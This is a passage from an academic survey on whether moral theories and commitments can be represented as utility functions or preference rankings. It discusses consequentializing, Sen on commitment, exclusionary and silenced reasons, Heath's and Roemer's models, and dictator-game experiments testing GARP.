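Dilemmas are harder for her. Suppose that violating a right is always wrong and that people sometimes can't avoid violating one. In those cases every option is wrong, but a complete ranking of a finite menu always has something at the top. Brown argues that dilemmas remain impossible even if the ranking is incomplete, so that neither of two options ranks at least as high as the other, because an option is among the best as long as nothing beats it. If he promises a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury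 Cathedral, she can complain if Stonehenge is more impressive, but not if the two can't be compared. On this view, both options in the supposed dilemma are permissible. Brown welcomes this result because he finds dilemmas implausible and because it shows that consequentialism has some content. But for those who believe in dilemmas, a utility function can represent which option is the lesser evil, but not that choosing it is still wrong.

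### Permissions to do less than the best

The dominance condition causes trouble for permissions. Nair describes Carol, who loves her job at a non-profit that helps the global poor. If she went into finance and donated her earnings, she would help slightly more people. Many people think either choice is permissible.

A ranking could permit both jobs by making them tie. But suppose there is a second finance job, exactly like the first except that it pays more, so she could help a few more people. She may still stay at the non-profit. But if she does go into finance, and the better-paid job requires no extra sacrifice, we may think she should take it. The non-profit would then tie with each finance job, although the better-paid one ranks above the other, which violates transitivity.

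Brown gives an example of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough, in which an option is permissible if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as every alternative.

| Menu (total wellbeing) | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| w₁ (100), w₂ (80), w₃ (120) | w₁ and w₃ |
| w₁ (100), w₂ (80), w₄ (60) | w₁ and w₂ |

On the first menu, w₁ is permissible and w₂ is wrong, since 80 is less than 80% of 120. By dominance, w₂ should be wrong whenever w₁ is available, but w₂ is permissible on the second menu, so no fixed ranking of the worlds yields both results.

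An incomplete ranking works better here than it did for dilemmas. Suppose Carol's present job is not comparable with either finance job, and an option is permissible whenever no alternative ranks above it. Then she may stay where she is or take the better-paid finance job. But we can no longer tell from the verdicts alone whether two options are equally good or can't be compared. Brown proves that if the verdicts fit only one ranking of this kind, then no two distinct worlds in it are equally good. He regards this as a reason not to define consequentialism this way.

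Permissions are nevertheless a milder departure from consequentialism than prohibitions. Carol doesn't have to do what is best, but she may. Prohibitions seem to conflict even with the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. The case of Mary and John doesn't prove this, because if w₁ and w₂ are equally good, neither person is required to avoid the better outcome. Nair, in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, argues that we can establish the conflict with the modest assumption that if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better.

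His argument uses cases structured like a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do worse by their own standards if both take the option that is better for each separately. Suppose Ann and Ben have each promised to do something today. If Ann breaks her promise, Ben will avoid breaking two promises next week, and if Ben breaks his, Ann will avoid breaking two. The table shows how many promises each breaks in total.

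| | Ben keeps today's promise | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps today's promise | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 3 |
| Ann breaks it | Ann 3, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

If Ann and Ben should each care mainly about keeping their own promises, both should prefer the outcome in which they both break today's promise to the one in which they both keep it. By Nair's assumption, that outcome is better. They could get there from the outcome in which both keep their promises in two steps, with Ben breaking his promise first and Ann then breaking hers. Since the final outcome is better than the first, at least one step must be an improvement. But the constraint rules out both steps, so at least one of the two people must sometimes refrain from bringing about the better of two outcomes.

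### From verdicts to cardinal rankings

A theory's verdicts determine only the order in which outcomes are ranked, as with Ruth's outcomes. A theorem that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proved in 1959 can give meaning to the differences between the numbers assigned to outcomes without using gambles. It relies instead on how often people choose each option.

Suppose that people in Carol's position choose the non-profit over finance twice as often as the reverse, and that these odds remain two to one whatever else is available. If the odds between every pair of options are constant in this way, there is a function v such that the probability of choosing x from a menu S is

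P(x, S) = v(x) / (the sum of v(y) for every y in S)

Only the unit of v is arbitrary, so we can say that the non-profit has twice the value of finance on this scale. But it is hard to give the scale a moral meaning. If Carol may do either, the frequencies reflect which permissible option people tend to take, and people may take it because the office is nearer. The problem is worse for prohibitions, because a conscientious person never chooses murder. There are then no odds between murder and anything else, so the frequencies can't show how much worse murder is than breaking a promise.

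### Relevant properties and how they weigh

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent moral theories without starting from a ranking of outcomes. They describe a theory by which properties of the options matter in each situation and how sets of those properties weigh against one another. Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K, and let ⊵ mean "weighs at least as much as". An option x is permissible in K if and only if

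N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every option y available in K

Dietrich and List apply this to a well-known case by the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if Jim, who is passing by, kills the tenth. If the number of deaths is all that matters, Jim should accept. They get the opposite result by adding the property that the person choosing does the killing, and letting any set of properties that lacks this one outweigh any set that includes it. Jim must then refuse. The captain may not kill the ten either, because that option has the same property when he is the one choosing, so he and Jim don't need separate lists of what matters.

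The method also covers the theories that violate Brown's other conditions. For the satisficer, the relevant property is having at least 80% as much wellbeing as every alternative, and whether w₂ has it depends on the other available options. For someone who believes in moral dilemmas, Dietrich and List allow a set of properties that doesn't weigh at least as much as itself. An option with those properties is wrong even if it is the only one available.

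Two theories can agree about every act but differ about which properties are relevant. Ethical egoists think that each person should pursue her own wellbeing. In one version of egoism, Ann's wellbeing is relevant when Ann chooses and Ben's is relevant when Ben chooses, so different properties matter for different people. In another version, the same property is relevant for everyone, namely the wellbeing of the person choosing. The two versions never disagree about what anyone should do. Dietrich and List compare them to scientific theories that make the same predictions but explain them differently.

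This allows us to distinguish Ruth from Paul, who is afraid of gossip, but we have to learn their reasons from somewhere else. The method also needs a limit on which properties can count, such as a ban on "being this option on this menu". Without such a limit, it is again open to the charge of emptiness.

### What a rewritten theory is for

S. Andrew Schroeder thinks that philosophers have defended consequentializing for three different reasons, and that they often fail to distinguish them. Portmore's earlier work relies on the appeal of the idea that one may always bring about the best outcome. Someone who rewrites her theory as a ranking of outcomes can keep this idea without accepting the implausible verdicts of utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness. Mark Schroeder doubts that a ranking relative to each person preserves the idea, because what is best relative to one person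 needn't be best. S. Andrew Schroeder objects that the rewritten theory may lose the original explanation of why acts are wrong. A contractualist, for instance, thinks that acts are wrong because of what people could reasonably agree to. If she has to say instead that they are wrong because they rank low, she gives up the explanation that attracted her to contractualism.

Dreier goes further and suggests that a theory and its rewritten version are the same theory in different notation, since calling an outcome good means little more than that we should choose it. Schroeder replies that some theories contain two different sorts of consideration. Robert Nozick, for example, discusses the view that we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, whereas the prohibition divides acts into those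 that violate it and those that don't, so a person who holds this view has a reason to use the word "goodness" only for happiness. Schroeder also observes that Dreier's defence undermines Portmore's, because if the original and the rewritten version are the same theory, one can't be more attractive than the other.

The third defence is that a common format makes theories easier to compare. This practical defence is the closest to an economist's reason for using utility functions, and it doesn't challenge anyone's moral views. But Schroeder warns that the format can hide distinctions. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. A deontologist may think this is wrong even though it has a better result than leaving them unvaccinated. In a single ranking, the vaccination might come just below the worst permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity.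 From the ranking alone, we couldn't tell an act that does good by forbidden means from one that merely doesn't do enough good.

### Does the ranking explain the prohibition?

If we place Mac's murder of Jack last because we already think it wrong, the ranking can't be what makes it wrong. Portmore tries to give the ranking an independent basis. He starts from Kant's idea that people have a value that calls for respect, and that we don't honour it by producing more people. If we respect people, he argues, we will aim not to treat them as mere means, and this aim should usually take priority over minimising murders. Mac should therefore prefer not to murder Jack, and on this account the murder is wrong because he should rank the outcomes that way.

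Critics have called such preferences self-indulgent because they seem to be about keeping oneself free of wrongdoing. Portmore answers with an example in which you have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given Vladimir and Vasily one dose each. One dose is enough to kill. You then receive two doses of antidote, each of which counteracts one dose of poison. If you wanted above all to avoid being a murderer, you would save Valentino. But you have already treated him as a mere means, and saving him won't undo that, so Portmore's ranking can favor saving the other two. The example shows that a ranking can forbid Mac from committing murder without being about his moral record.

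It doesn't show that we need the ranking. A defender of constraints could accept that people are owed respect and conclude directly that we must not use them in certain ways. Portmore replies that the defender needs aims anyway. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, which suggests that keeping promises is one of the things she should want. He thinks that once we know what people should want and how much, a separate list of prohibitions adds nothing.

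Portmore also argues that aims can settle cases that prohibitions can't. Suppose Lupe was so drunk last night that there is no fact about whether she made a real promise to vote for a certain candidate. With only a prohibition on breaking promises, it may be indeterminate whether she is permitted to vote for someone else. But she can aim for it to be definitely true that she has broken no promise, and weigh that aim against the benefits of electing a better candidate. This is an advantage, although the answer depends on the weights. Respect for persons may explain why not using people should have priority, but Portmore still has to consult his judgement about cases to decide whether preventing fifty murders, or five hundred, would justify committing one.

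Richard Yetter Chappell approaches the connection from the other side. In *Preference and Prevention*, he argues that whoever accepts a constraint should also prefer that people respect it, and that this leads to trouble. Suppose that Mac could prevent five murders by committing one, and compare three outcomes:

- Mac refrains, and the five murders take place.
- Mac murders Jack and prevents the other five.
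- Mac murders Jack but fails to prevent the other five.

If we accept the constraint, we should prefer the first outcome to the second. The second is far better than the third, because five more people survive. The first must therefore also be far better than the third, although they differ by only one murder.

With the weights used earlier, Mac's utilities for the three outcomes are −5, −10 and −15. The large gap between the first and the third comes from the special weight he gives to his own murders, and a defender of agent-relative rankings will think he ought to give them that weight. But a bystander has no murder of her own to avoid. Her utilities are −5, −1 and −6, so she should hope that Mac kills Jack, even if she believes that it would be wrong. To hope that he refrains, she would have to care more about Jack's murder than about the other five murders combined.

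## Acting on a commitment against one's own goals

An agent-relative ranking describes Mac as a man who gets as much as he can of what he wants, which includes not murdering anyone. Sen pioneered such rankings, but he doubted that they describe every conscientious person. He thought people sometimes act against their own welfare because of a commitment, and later argued that they can also act against their own goals.

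### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, starts from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's remark that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth himself considered most real people "impure" egoists, and Sen asks why economists kept the assumption anyway. One reason he finds is that they can make it true by definition. If economists define preference in terms of choice, as Samuelson did, then anyone whose choices are consistent maximises her own utility, whether egoist, altruist or militant. The theory treats choice as the only evidence of preference.

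Sen distinguished two ways other people can affect a choice, sympathy and commitment. Suppose you learn that the police are torturing a prisoner. If the knowledge makes you ill, you have sympathy, because the prisoner's suffering lowers your own welfare. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic, since a person who relieves the prisoner's pain also relieves her own. Mark Peacock finds two types of sympathy in Sen's essay, contemplative and active. He treats the contemplative type, in which someone can be miserable about the news without doing anything about it, as more basic.

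Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. When asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, the second boy's enjoyment of the large one should console him. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, even though it would have left him worse off. We can infer this motive only from his complaint, because he would have chosen the same apple in either case.

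A person can act on a commitment without sacrificing her own interests. She may keep a promise that happens to benefit her, and we can ask whether she would have kept it if it hadn't. A commitment also doesn't have to be moral. Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, points out that Sen's definition covers a person who follows the rules of her club.

### Four jobs for one ordering

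According to Sen, economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to happen and her actual choices. Sen thought that someone who had no use for these distinctions might be perfectly consistent but would be a fool.

To see how the four can differ, suppose Ida and Tom fish the same lake and have agreed to limit their catch. Each can keep to the limit or secretly overfish. The table gives their welfare.

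| | Tom keeps to the limit | Tom overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ida keeps to the limit | Ida 3, Tom 3 | Ida 1, Tom 4 |
| Ida overfishes | Ida 4, Tom 1 | Ida 2, Tom 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of them gains 1 by overfishing, whatever the other does, but if both overfish, they get 2 each instead of 3.

Suppose Ida sympathizes with Tom, so that her welfare rises by a fraction s of whatever he gets. If Tom keeps to the limit, she gets 3 + 3s by keeping to it and 4 + s by overfishing. If he overfishes, she gets 1 + 4s by keeping to it and 2 + 2s by overfishing. In both cases, she does better by keeping to the limit when s is greater than 1/2, so the usual theory can explain her choice as serving her own welfare. If Ida is instead committed, her welfare is as shown in the table, and she keeps to the limit even though overfishing would give her more.

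The economist John Harsanyi had already given people two orderings, one for their subjective preferences and one for their ethical preferences. But as *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains, Sen objected that this gives a person no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed that we express moral judgements by ranking whole preference rankings. Ida might compare three:

- The selfish ranking follows the table. She likes it best when she alone overfishes, then when both keep to the limit, then when both overfish, and least when she alone keeps to the limit.
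- The assurance ranking moves mutual restraint to the top and leaves the rest in order. She then keeps to the limit if she expects Tom to do so.
- The other-regarding ranking puts mutual restraint first, restraint by her alone second, overfishing by her alone third and overfishing by both last. She then keeps to the limit whatever Tom does.

A morality might place the other-regarding ranking above the assurance ranking, and the assurance ranking above the selfish one. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, and a detailed enough morality could rank all 24. Ranking the rankings allows for judgements that a single ideal ranking leaves out. For example, Ida can think that her attitude to the lake is better than pure selfishness but worse than it should be.

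Sen also noticed that people can benefit by acting as if they had a ranking they don't have. If Ida and Tom both act on the other-regarding ranking, they get 3 each, which is better than 2 even by their actual, selfish rankings. But a ranking of rankings doesn't determine which one a person acts on. Ida may put the other-regarding ranking at the top and still go out at night with a second net. The ranking of rankings represents her judgement of her preferences, as Frankfurt's second-order volitions do, but an account of commitment still has to explain how that judgement affects what she does.

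### Sen's stronger claim

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen separated three assumptions that economists often run together:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she makes every choice in pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

A person violates the first assumption if she suffers when others suffer, and the second if she makes herself worse off to preserve a lake for future generations. Sen makes the stronger claim that people sometimes violate the third. This claim goes well beyond the 1977 argument, because a person's own goals can include unselfish goals such as world peace.

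The prisoner's dilemma shows why Sen wanted to go further. Suppose Ida gives everything she earns to a school, Tom gives everything he earns to a hospice, and neither cares about the other's cause. If the numbers in the table now measure the good they do for their causes, each still does better by overfishing, whatever the other does, and both causes end up with 2 instead of 3. The dilemma remains as long as their goals differ, even if those goals are unselfish. Sen thought Ida might keep to the limit because she recognises that Tom has goals too, even if she doesn't adopt them. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, notes that Sen's description of such choices closely resembles his earlier description of acting on an as-if ranking.

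Lehtinen takes the example of an airline passenger from a 2005 paper by Sen. The passenger lowers the window shade for a neighbour who is playing a computer game, though he would be happier if the neighbour did something else. In Sen's view, the passenger respects the neighbour's goal without sharing it.

### Hausman on commitment as a source of preference

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, divide Sen's critique into three steps: commitments matter in human behaviour, rational choice theory can't accommodate them, and we therefore need a different theory of rational action. Hausman and the philosopher Philip Pettit accept the first step and reject the second, for different reasons.

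Hausman argues in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) that, since a person's total ranking already reflects her commitments, she can't choose against her preferences by acting on one. On this view, the numbers for Ida's welfare are not yet her preferences. Suppose that breaking the agreement counts for −2 in her total ranking:

| | Tom keeps to the limit | Tom overfishes |
|---|---|---|
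| Ida keeps to the limit | 3 | 1 |
| Ida overfishes | 2 | 0 |

She now prefers to keep to the limit whatever Tom does. Once we include her commitment, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, so she isn't defying her preferences. Any penalty greater than 1 would have the same effect.

This reply has two drawbacks, which Hausman accepts. An economist can't tell whether two people are in a prisoner's dilemma until she knows what they are committed to, and a total ranking no longer measures welfare. When Tom overfishes, Ida ranks keeping to the limit above overfishing, by 1 to 0, but her welfare would be 1 if she kept to it and 2 if she didn't. An adviser who inferred from her choice that restraint makes her better off would be mistaken. Hausman's ordering therefore does two of Sen's four jobs. It records what Ida judges best and predicts what she chooses, but it doesn't show her interest or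 her welfare. Sen's complaint still applies to every economist who treats satisfied preferences as a measure of how well people are doing.

As with Ruth and Paul, the same numbers can fit people with different reasons. A second Ida might keep to the limit because overfishing means working at night, and the lost sleep counts for −2. If Tom releases both women from the agreement, the first will start overfishing and the second won't. Hausman can explain this difference because he separates a preference from the factors that produce it. But he can't get the explanation from the preference alone, and this is where he and Sen come closest to agreeing.

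### Pettit on action without a goal of one's own

In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), Pettit disputes the claim that people can act on something other than their own goals. He agrees that people depart from self-interest all the time. He also accepts that they change their goals out of consideration for others, which he calls goal-modifying commitment. But he finds it "highly implausible" that they act on other people's goals in place of their own, which he calls goal-displacing commitment.

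His argument relies on how we ordinarily explain an action, which is by what a person is trying to achieve and how she believes she can achieve it. Suppose the first table records everything Ida is trying to achieve, and she keeps to the limit even though she knows she would achieve more of it by overfishing. If she is trying to honour the agreement, or to leave Tom his share, then the table omitted one of her goals. If she isn't trying to do anything by keeping to the limit, it is hard to see her restraint as something she did on purpose.

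Pettit suspects that the puzzle arises from an ambiguity in the word "desire". Some desires are phenomenal, meaning that a person feels their pull. A committed person may feel no pull towards what she does, so it can seem that no desire moves her. But given her beliefs, she can still be set on doing it, and rational choice theory requires desire only in this thinner sense.

Pauer-Studer thinks that Pettit takes goal displacement too literally. She gives the example of an unsuccessful writer who drops the goal of writing and decides to become a musician. Nobody finds it mysterious that one goal has displaced another here. But as she recognises, the new goal belongs to the same person as the old one, whereas Ida and Tom are two people. Her answer depends on distinguishing a person's social identity from the more abstract identity of someone able to reflect on her reasons.

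Whether Pettit is right depends on what we count as a goal. We usually expect someone who has a goal to look for ways of achieving it. If the passenger had the goal that his neighbour should play the game, he would have some reason to lend the man a charger when the battery ran out. But he has no inclination to do so, and only wants not to get in the way himself. Similarly, Ida won't take the fish herself, but if pike ate half of Tom's catch, she wouldn't feel obliged to make up the loss.

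Pettit could reply that not getting in the way is also a goal. This is a coherent use of the word, and an agent-relative ranking can represent such a goal. But if whatever a person does on purpose counts as pursuing her goal, self-goal choice is true by definition, and economists can't use it to predict that Ida will overfish. If a goal is instead a result she is prepared to bring about by other means too, Sen's claim that people sometimes limit how they pursue their goals without making the limit another goal is true and fairly modest.

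### "What should we do?"

Hans Bernhard Schmid accepts all three steps of Sen's critique but agrees with Pettit that a person who acted only on someone else's goals would no longer be an agent. He suggests that committed people act on shared goals. Ida and Tom might together want to keep the lake full of fish, just as two people carrying a piano want to get it upstairs. Because they share the goal, Ida can act on it without pursuing a private goal of her own or adopting one of Tom's.

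Schmid takes up Anderson's argument that we have to know what kind of agent is choosing before we can say which principle of rational choice applies. Maximising her own expected utility makes sense for someone who sees herself as an isolated individual and asks, "What should I do?" If Ida and Tom saw themselves as members of a group, they would ask, "What should we do?" and compare joint plans. Each of them gets more if both keep to the limit than if both overfish. Ida would then keep to the limit because that is her part of the plan, and she wouldn't need to care more about Tom than before.

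In the prisoner's dilemma, Hausman's penalty of 2 produces the same choice. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, two economists who developed theories of reasoning as a team, emphasized a game in which group reasoning is harder to reproduce with a preference ordering. Suppose Ida and Tom need each other's help to launch a boat and must decide separately which cove to go to. They get 3 each if they both go north, 1 each if they both go south, and nothing if they go to different coves.

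Almost anyone would go north. But Ida's preferences give her a reason only to go wherever Tom goes, and his give him a reason only to go wherever she goes. If each expects the other to go south, both do best by going south. A group that asks what it should do can settle the matter, because its best plan is obviously for both to go north. Giving Ida a bonus of 2 for going north would not reproduce this reasoning, because she would then go north even if she knew that Tom had already gone south, where joining him is worth only 1. She has learned from group reasoning how to act on the preferences she already had.

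Anderson's account is weaker when only one person thinks as a member of the group. If Tom regards himself as a lone fisherman, Ida will do her part in a plan that nobody else is following, and she will get 1. Anderson needs to explain when Ida may treat him as a member of the group. A sceptic will also ask why Ida should think of herself as part of a group at all. Anderson can reply that thinking of oneself as an isolated individual also needs a justification, and that the principle of maximising one's own utility can't provide it.

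Pauer-Studer compares Anderson with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, since both derive the rules of rational action from the identity of the person acting and, like Kant, end up close to the rules of morality. She argues that Sen doesn't need to go so far. His account only requires that people can examine their goals critically, and they can do that without being committed in advance to any moral principle.

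### Exclusionary reasons

So far, a commitment has counted as one more thing to weigh or as part of a joint plan. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz argued that there are also exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, however much those weigh. In one example, Colin has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. If he sends his son to a private school, he won't be able to give up his job and write a book, but his promise is a reason not to decide on that basis.

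Let us put numbers on the example:

| | Son's interests | Colin's book |
|---|---|---|
| Private school | 6 | 0 |
| Local school | 5 | 10 |

If Colin added everything up, he would choose the local school by 15 to 6. But because of his promise he must leave out the second column, so he chooses the private school. He may still think that the book is worth writing and that he has given up a lot. His promise prevents him from acting on the book's value in this decision, but it doesn't make the book less valuable.

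A utility function that counts only the son's interests reproduces Colin's choice. It differs from lexical priority for the son, which would let Colin's book break the tie if two schools were equally good for the boy. The promise forbids this too, so Colin might as well toss a coin. Completeness and transitivity create no difficulty. The function also has to apply only to decisions about education, because Colin is free to consider his book when he chooses a car.

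The copy still omits Colin's reasons, which his promise covers as well as his choice. Suppose the local school turns out to be better for his son, but Colin picks it because he wants to write. He has chosen the top option in the ranking and still broken his promise. To represent this, we would have to describe the options as "choosing the local school for the boy's sake" and "choosing it for the sake of the book". But Colin can't choose his reasons the way he chooses a school.

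Critics doubt that exclusion differs from weight. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry suggested that second-order reasons can raise or lower the weight of other reasons, with exclusion as the extreme case in which the weight falls to zero. Raz himself allows that an exclusionary reason has a limited scope. Colin's promise, for example, wouldn't entitle him to cheat another child out of a place. If a promise stops excluding a reason whenever that reason is important enough, exclusion seems to depend on weight after all. But some limits don't depend on importance. Colin's wife was asking him to disregard even a book that would change literature, but she wasn't asking him to disregard justice to another child.

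### Silenced reasons

In two papers from the late 1970s, John McDowell said that the requirements of virtue silence certain considerations, so that for a virtuous person they don't count as reasons at all in the circumstances. The chance to profit by doing wrong is no reason for such a person to do it, so there is nothing to exclude or outweigh. Colin's book, by contrast, remains a reason, though he may not act on it. McDowell uses silencing to explain Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence. A continent person does the right thing after struggling with temptation, while a virtuous person does it without a struggle.

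Suppose Clara and Vera each find a wallet and return it. Clara is continent, meaning that she does the right thing although the money tempts her. Vera is virtuous, so stolen money doesn't attract her. We might give returning the wallet a utility of 0 for both women, and keeping it a utility of m − 10,000 for Clara, where m is the amount of money inside, and −10,000 for Vera. Both return every wallet with less than 10,000 in it, so we can't tell from their choices in that range which of them is virtuous.

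Under risk, the two functions can come apart. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the owner threw the wallet away and doesn't want it back, in which case keeping it would do no harm and have a utility of m for either woman. The expected utility of keeping it is then

Clara: 0.8m + 0.2(m − 10,000) = m − 2,000

Vera: 0.8m + 0.2(−10,000) = 0.8m − 2,000

Clara keeps the wallet if it holds more than 2,000, and Vera only if it holds more than 2,500. Clara counts the money even when keeping it is theft. So a utility function can represent part of McDowell's idea, that the money adds nothing when it belongs to someone else. But it represents Vera as comparing theft with honesty and finding theft 10,000 worse, and on McDowell's account she makes no such comparison.

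Silencing is more plausible in the wallet case than in cases of danger. A soldier who holds a bridge and dies doing so seems to give up something he has strong reason to want, and if he saw no reason to run away, we might think him numb rather than brave. A defender of McDowell can say that the soldier knows how much he is losing but doesn't regard it as a reason to leave. It is easier to believe that the loss doesn't motivate him to leave than that it gives him no reason to, because the same loss would justify leaving a less important post.

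### "I cannot"

Bernard Williams was interested in people who consider what to do and conclude that they have no choice. In *Practical Necessity*, he compared the relation between "ought" and "must" to the relation between "best" and "only". Someone who decides she ought to refuse has ranked refusing above her other options, while someone who decides she must refuse has found that the others aren't really open to her.

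The engineer who turned down the gas chambers might say, "I can't do it." She has the skill, and nobody is stopping her, but she has thought about what the commission involves and sees no reason to try. A man with a phobia of lifts, by contrast, may try to step into one and fail, and may wish he could succeed. The engineer could do the work only unknowingly, if the client disguised the purpose of the building. Williams thought that such conclusions reveal a person's character, but that they aren't always moral. An artist, for example, may conclude in the same way that she has to leave a comfortable job.

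An economist could model this by deleting the commission from the engineer's menu. The model would correctly predict that no fee will change her mind, without assigning infinite negative utility to designing gas chambers. But it would treat her the same as an engineer who refuses because she never learned to design ventilation systems. It would also leave out her deliberation, which began with the commission on the menu and ended with her removing it.

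If we keep the commission among the engineer's options and rank it last, we record that refusing is best but not that refusing is the only thing she can do. The difference can affect her behaviour. Someone who ranks an option last may still want to know what the client is offering, in case it changes the ranking, but the engineer has no use for that information.

### Heath's ranking of actions

In *Following the Rules* (2008), Joseph Heath builds a formal model that treats principles as separate from beliefs and desires. Decision theory distinguishes actions, states of the world and outcomes. It connects beliefs with states and desires with outcomes but has no attitude that applies directly to actions, so Heath adds principles for that role. In his model, a person ranks outcomes by how much she wants them and actions by how appropriate they are under the norms she accepts, then combines the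 two rankings to decide what to do.

One simple way to combine them is

V(a) = EU(a) + k × n(a)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the outcomes of action a, n(a) is how well the action conforms to the norms, and k is how much weight she gives to norms in general. In the fishing case, let n be 1 for keeping to the limit and 0 for overfishing, and let k be 2. If Tom keeps to the limit, Ida's values are 5 for keeping to it and 4 for overfishing. If he overfishes, they are 3 and 2. She therefore keeps to the limit in both cases, although her utilities are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

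A preference ordering can easily copy Ida's choices. We include the action in the description of the outcome and add 2 to every outcome in which she keeps to the limit, which gives the same ranking as Hausman's penalty. But if utility measures everything Ida wants, adding 2 suggests that she wants to have agreements to keep. Suppose someone invites her to promise, for no reason, to wave at a lighthouse every morning, which would lower her utility by 0.5. If keeping a promise adds 2, she gains 1.5 by making the promise and keeping it. In Heath's model, a principle guides how she acts once she has promised, and needn't give her any reason to make promises. We can avoid the silly result by subtracting 2 for breaking a promise instead of adding 2 for keeping one, but we can see that we should only if we know that the 2 represents a principle.

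The separate ranking is also more informative when the rules change. If the village lowers the fishing limit, n changes but Ida's desire for fish and her respect for norms do not, and we can predict that she will fish less. With a single utility function, we would have to change the function and could not tell from it why it had changed.

Heath's model keeps principles out of the utility function, but this version still trades them against utility. If the reward for overfishing alone rose from 4 to 6, Ida would overfish whenever she expected Tom to keep to the limit, because 6 is greater than 3 + 2. The model could represent Raz's Colin or Williams's engineer only if k were infinite or if it no longer added principles and utility together.

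### Roemer's Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer keeps people's preferences as they are and changes how they choose. In *How We Cooperate* (2019), he observes that economists usually explain cooperation by adding something to the utility function, such as altruism or a taste for fairness, while still assuming that each person does what is best for her given what the others do. An outcome in which everyone does so is a Nash equilibrium. Roemer's Kantian optimiser instead asks which action she would most like everyone to take. If Ida reasons this way in the first table, she compares only the two cases in which she and Tom do the same thing. She gets 3 if both keep to the limit and 2 if both overfish, so she keeps to the limit.

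The method is more interesting when people choose how much to do. Suppose Ida fishes for x hours and Tom for y hours, and that each hour yields 12 − (x + y) fish, because the lake becomes harder to fish as they spend more time on it. Ida catches

x(12 − x − y)

If she takes Tom's hours, y, as given, her best choice is x = (12 − y)/2. Tom reasons in the same way, so they both fish for 4 hours and catch 16 fish each. If she instead asks how long she would like them both to fish, she maximises x(12 − 2x), which gives 3 hours and 18 fish each. If Tom fishes for 3 hours, she could catch 20.25 by fishing for 4.5. She wants more fish as much as anyone does, but she doesn't consider changing her hours while his stay the same.

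Suppose Ida is an ordinary optimiser who wants to maximise the total catch. If Tom fishes for 3 hours, she will also fish for 3, as a Kantian would. But if he fishes for 4, she will cut her time to 2 to protect the total, whereas the Kantian still fishes for 3. Giving her a brute preference for fishing exactly 3 hours would copy the Kantian's choices on this lake, but we would have to invent a new preference for a richer lake where each hour yields 20 − (x + y) fish, because the Kantian fishes for 5 hours there. If instead Ida likes fish and optimises in Roemer's way, someone who knows only those two facts about her can predict her choices on both lakes.

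Roemer's method works best when people are in similar positions, because "the same action" then has a clear meaning. When their positions differ, he proposes asking whether anyone would want everyone to change their effort by the same proportion. He also thinks people need to trust one another before they will reason this way, and Anderson's account was insecure because it depended on the same condition.

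Roemer's method is less Kantian than its name suggests. Kant asked whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle, whereas Roemer's optimiser asks which action, if everyone took it, would give her the most of what she already wants. If x and y are the quantities that two companies sell, and 12 − (x + y) is the price, the same equations describe a cartel. The companies sell 3 units each instead of 4, the price rises from 4 to 6, and each earns 18 instead of 16, at the expense of their customers.

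## Experiments on whether people trade moral values like other goods

We made up the utilities of Ida, Mac and the engineer to show what a representation would look like. Experiments can show whether real people choose as if they had such utilities, and whether they stop doing so when a moral value is at stake. An outcome-based utility function depends only on what a choice leads to. Most experimenters take this to be the money each person ends up with. A preference ordering can also rank acts, motives and broken rules, so people's choices may still fit one even if an experiment rules out every outcome-based function.

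### The price of giving

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students play eight or eleven versions of the game. The students divided tokens whose value depended on who got them. In one version a token was worth two points to a student who kept it and one point to the stranger, and in another the values were reversed. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision. Depending on the version, a student gave up between a quarter of a point and four points for each point the stranger received.

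Two of these versions are enough to show how the researchers tested for consistency. Both have 60 tokens. Let x be the number of points a student gets and y the number the stranger gets. The possible divisions are

First version (keeping counts double): x/2 + y = 60

Second version (giving counts double): x + y/2 = 60

Suppose Nora chooses 20 points for herself and 50 for the stranger in the first version, and 50 for herself and 20 for the stranger in the second.

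1. In the first version, 50 for her and 20 for the stranger would have used only 25 + 20 = 45 tokens. With the other 15 she could have given both of them more. If she thinks more for both is better, her choice shows that she strictly prefers (20, 50) to (50, 20).
2. In the second version, 20 for her and 50 for the stranger would have used only 20 + 25 = 45 tokens. By the same reasoning, she strictly prefers (50, 20) to (20, 50).
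3. No preference ordering contains both of these preferences.

Economists call the general condition, which also covers longer chains of choices, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Selfish and unselfish people can both satisfy it:

| What the student aims for | First version | Second version |
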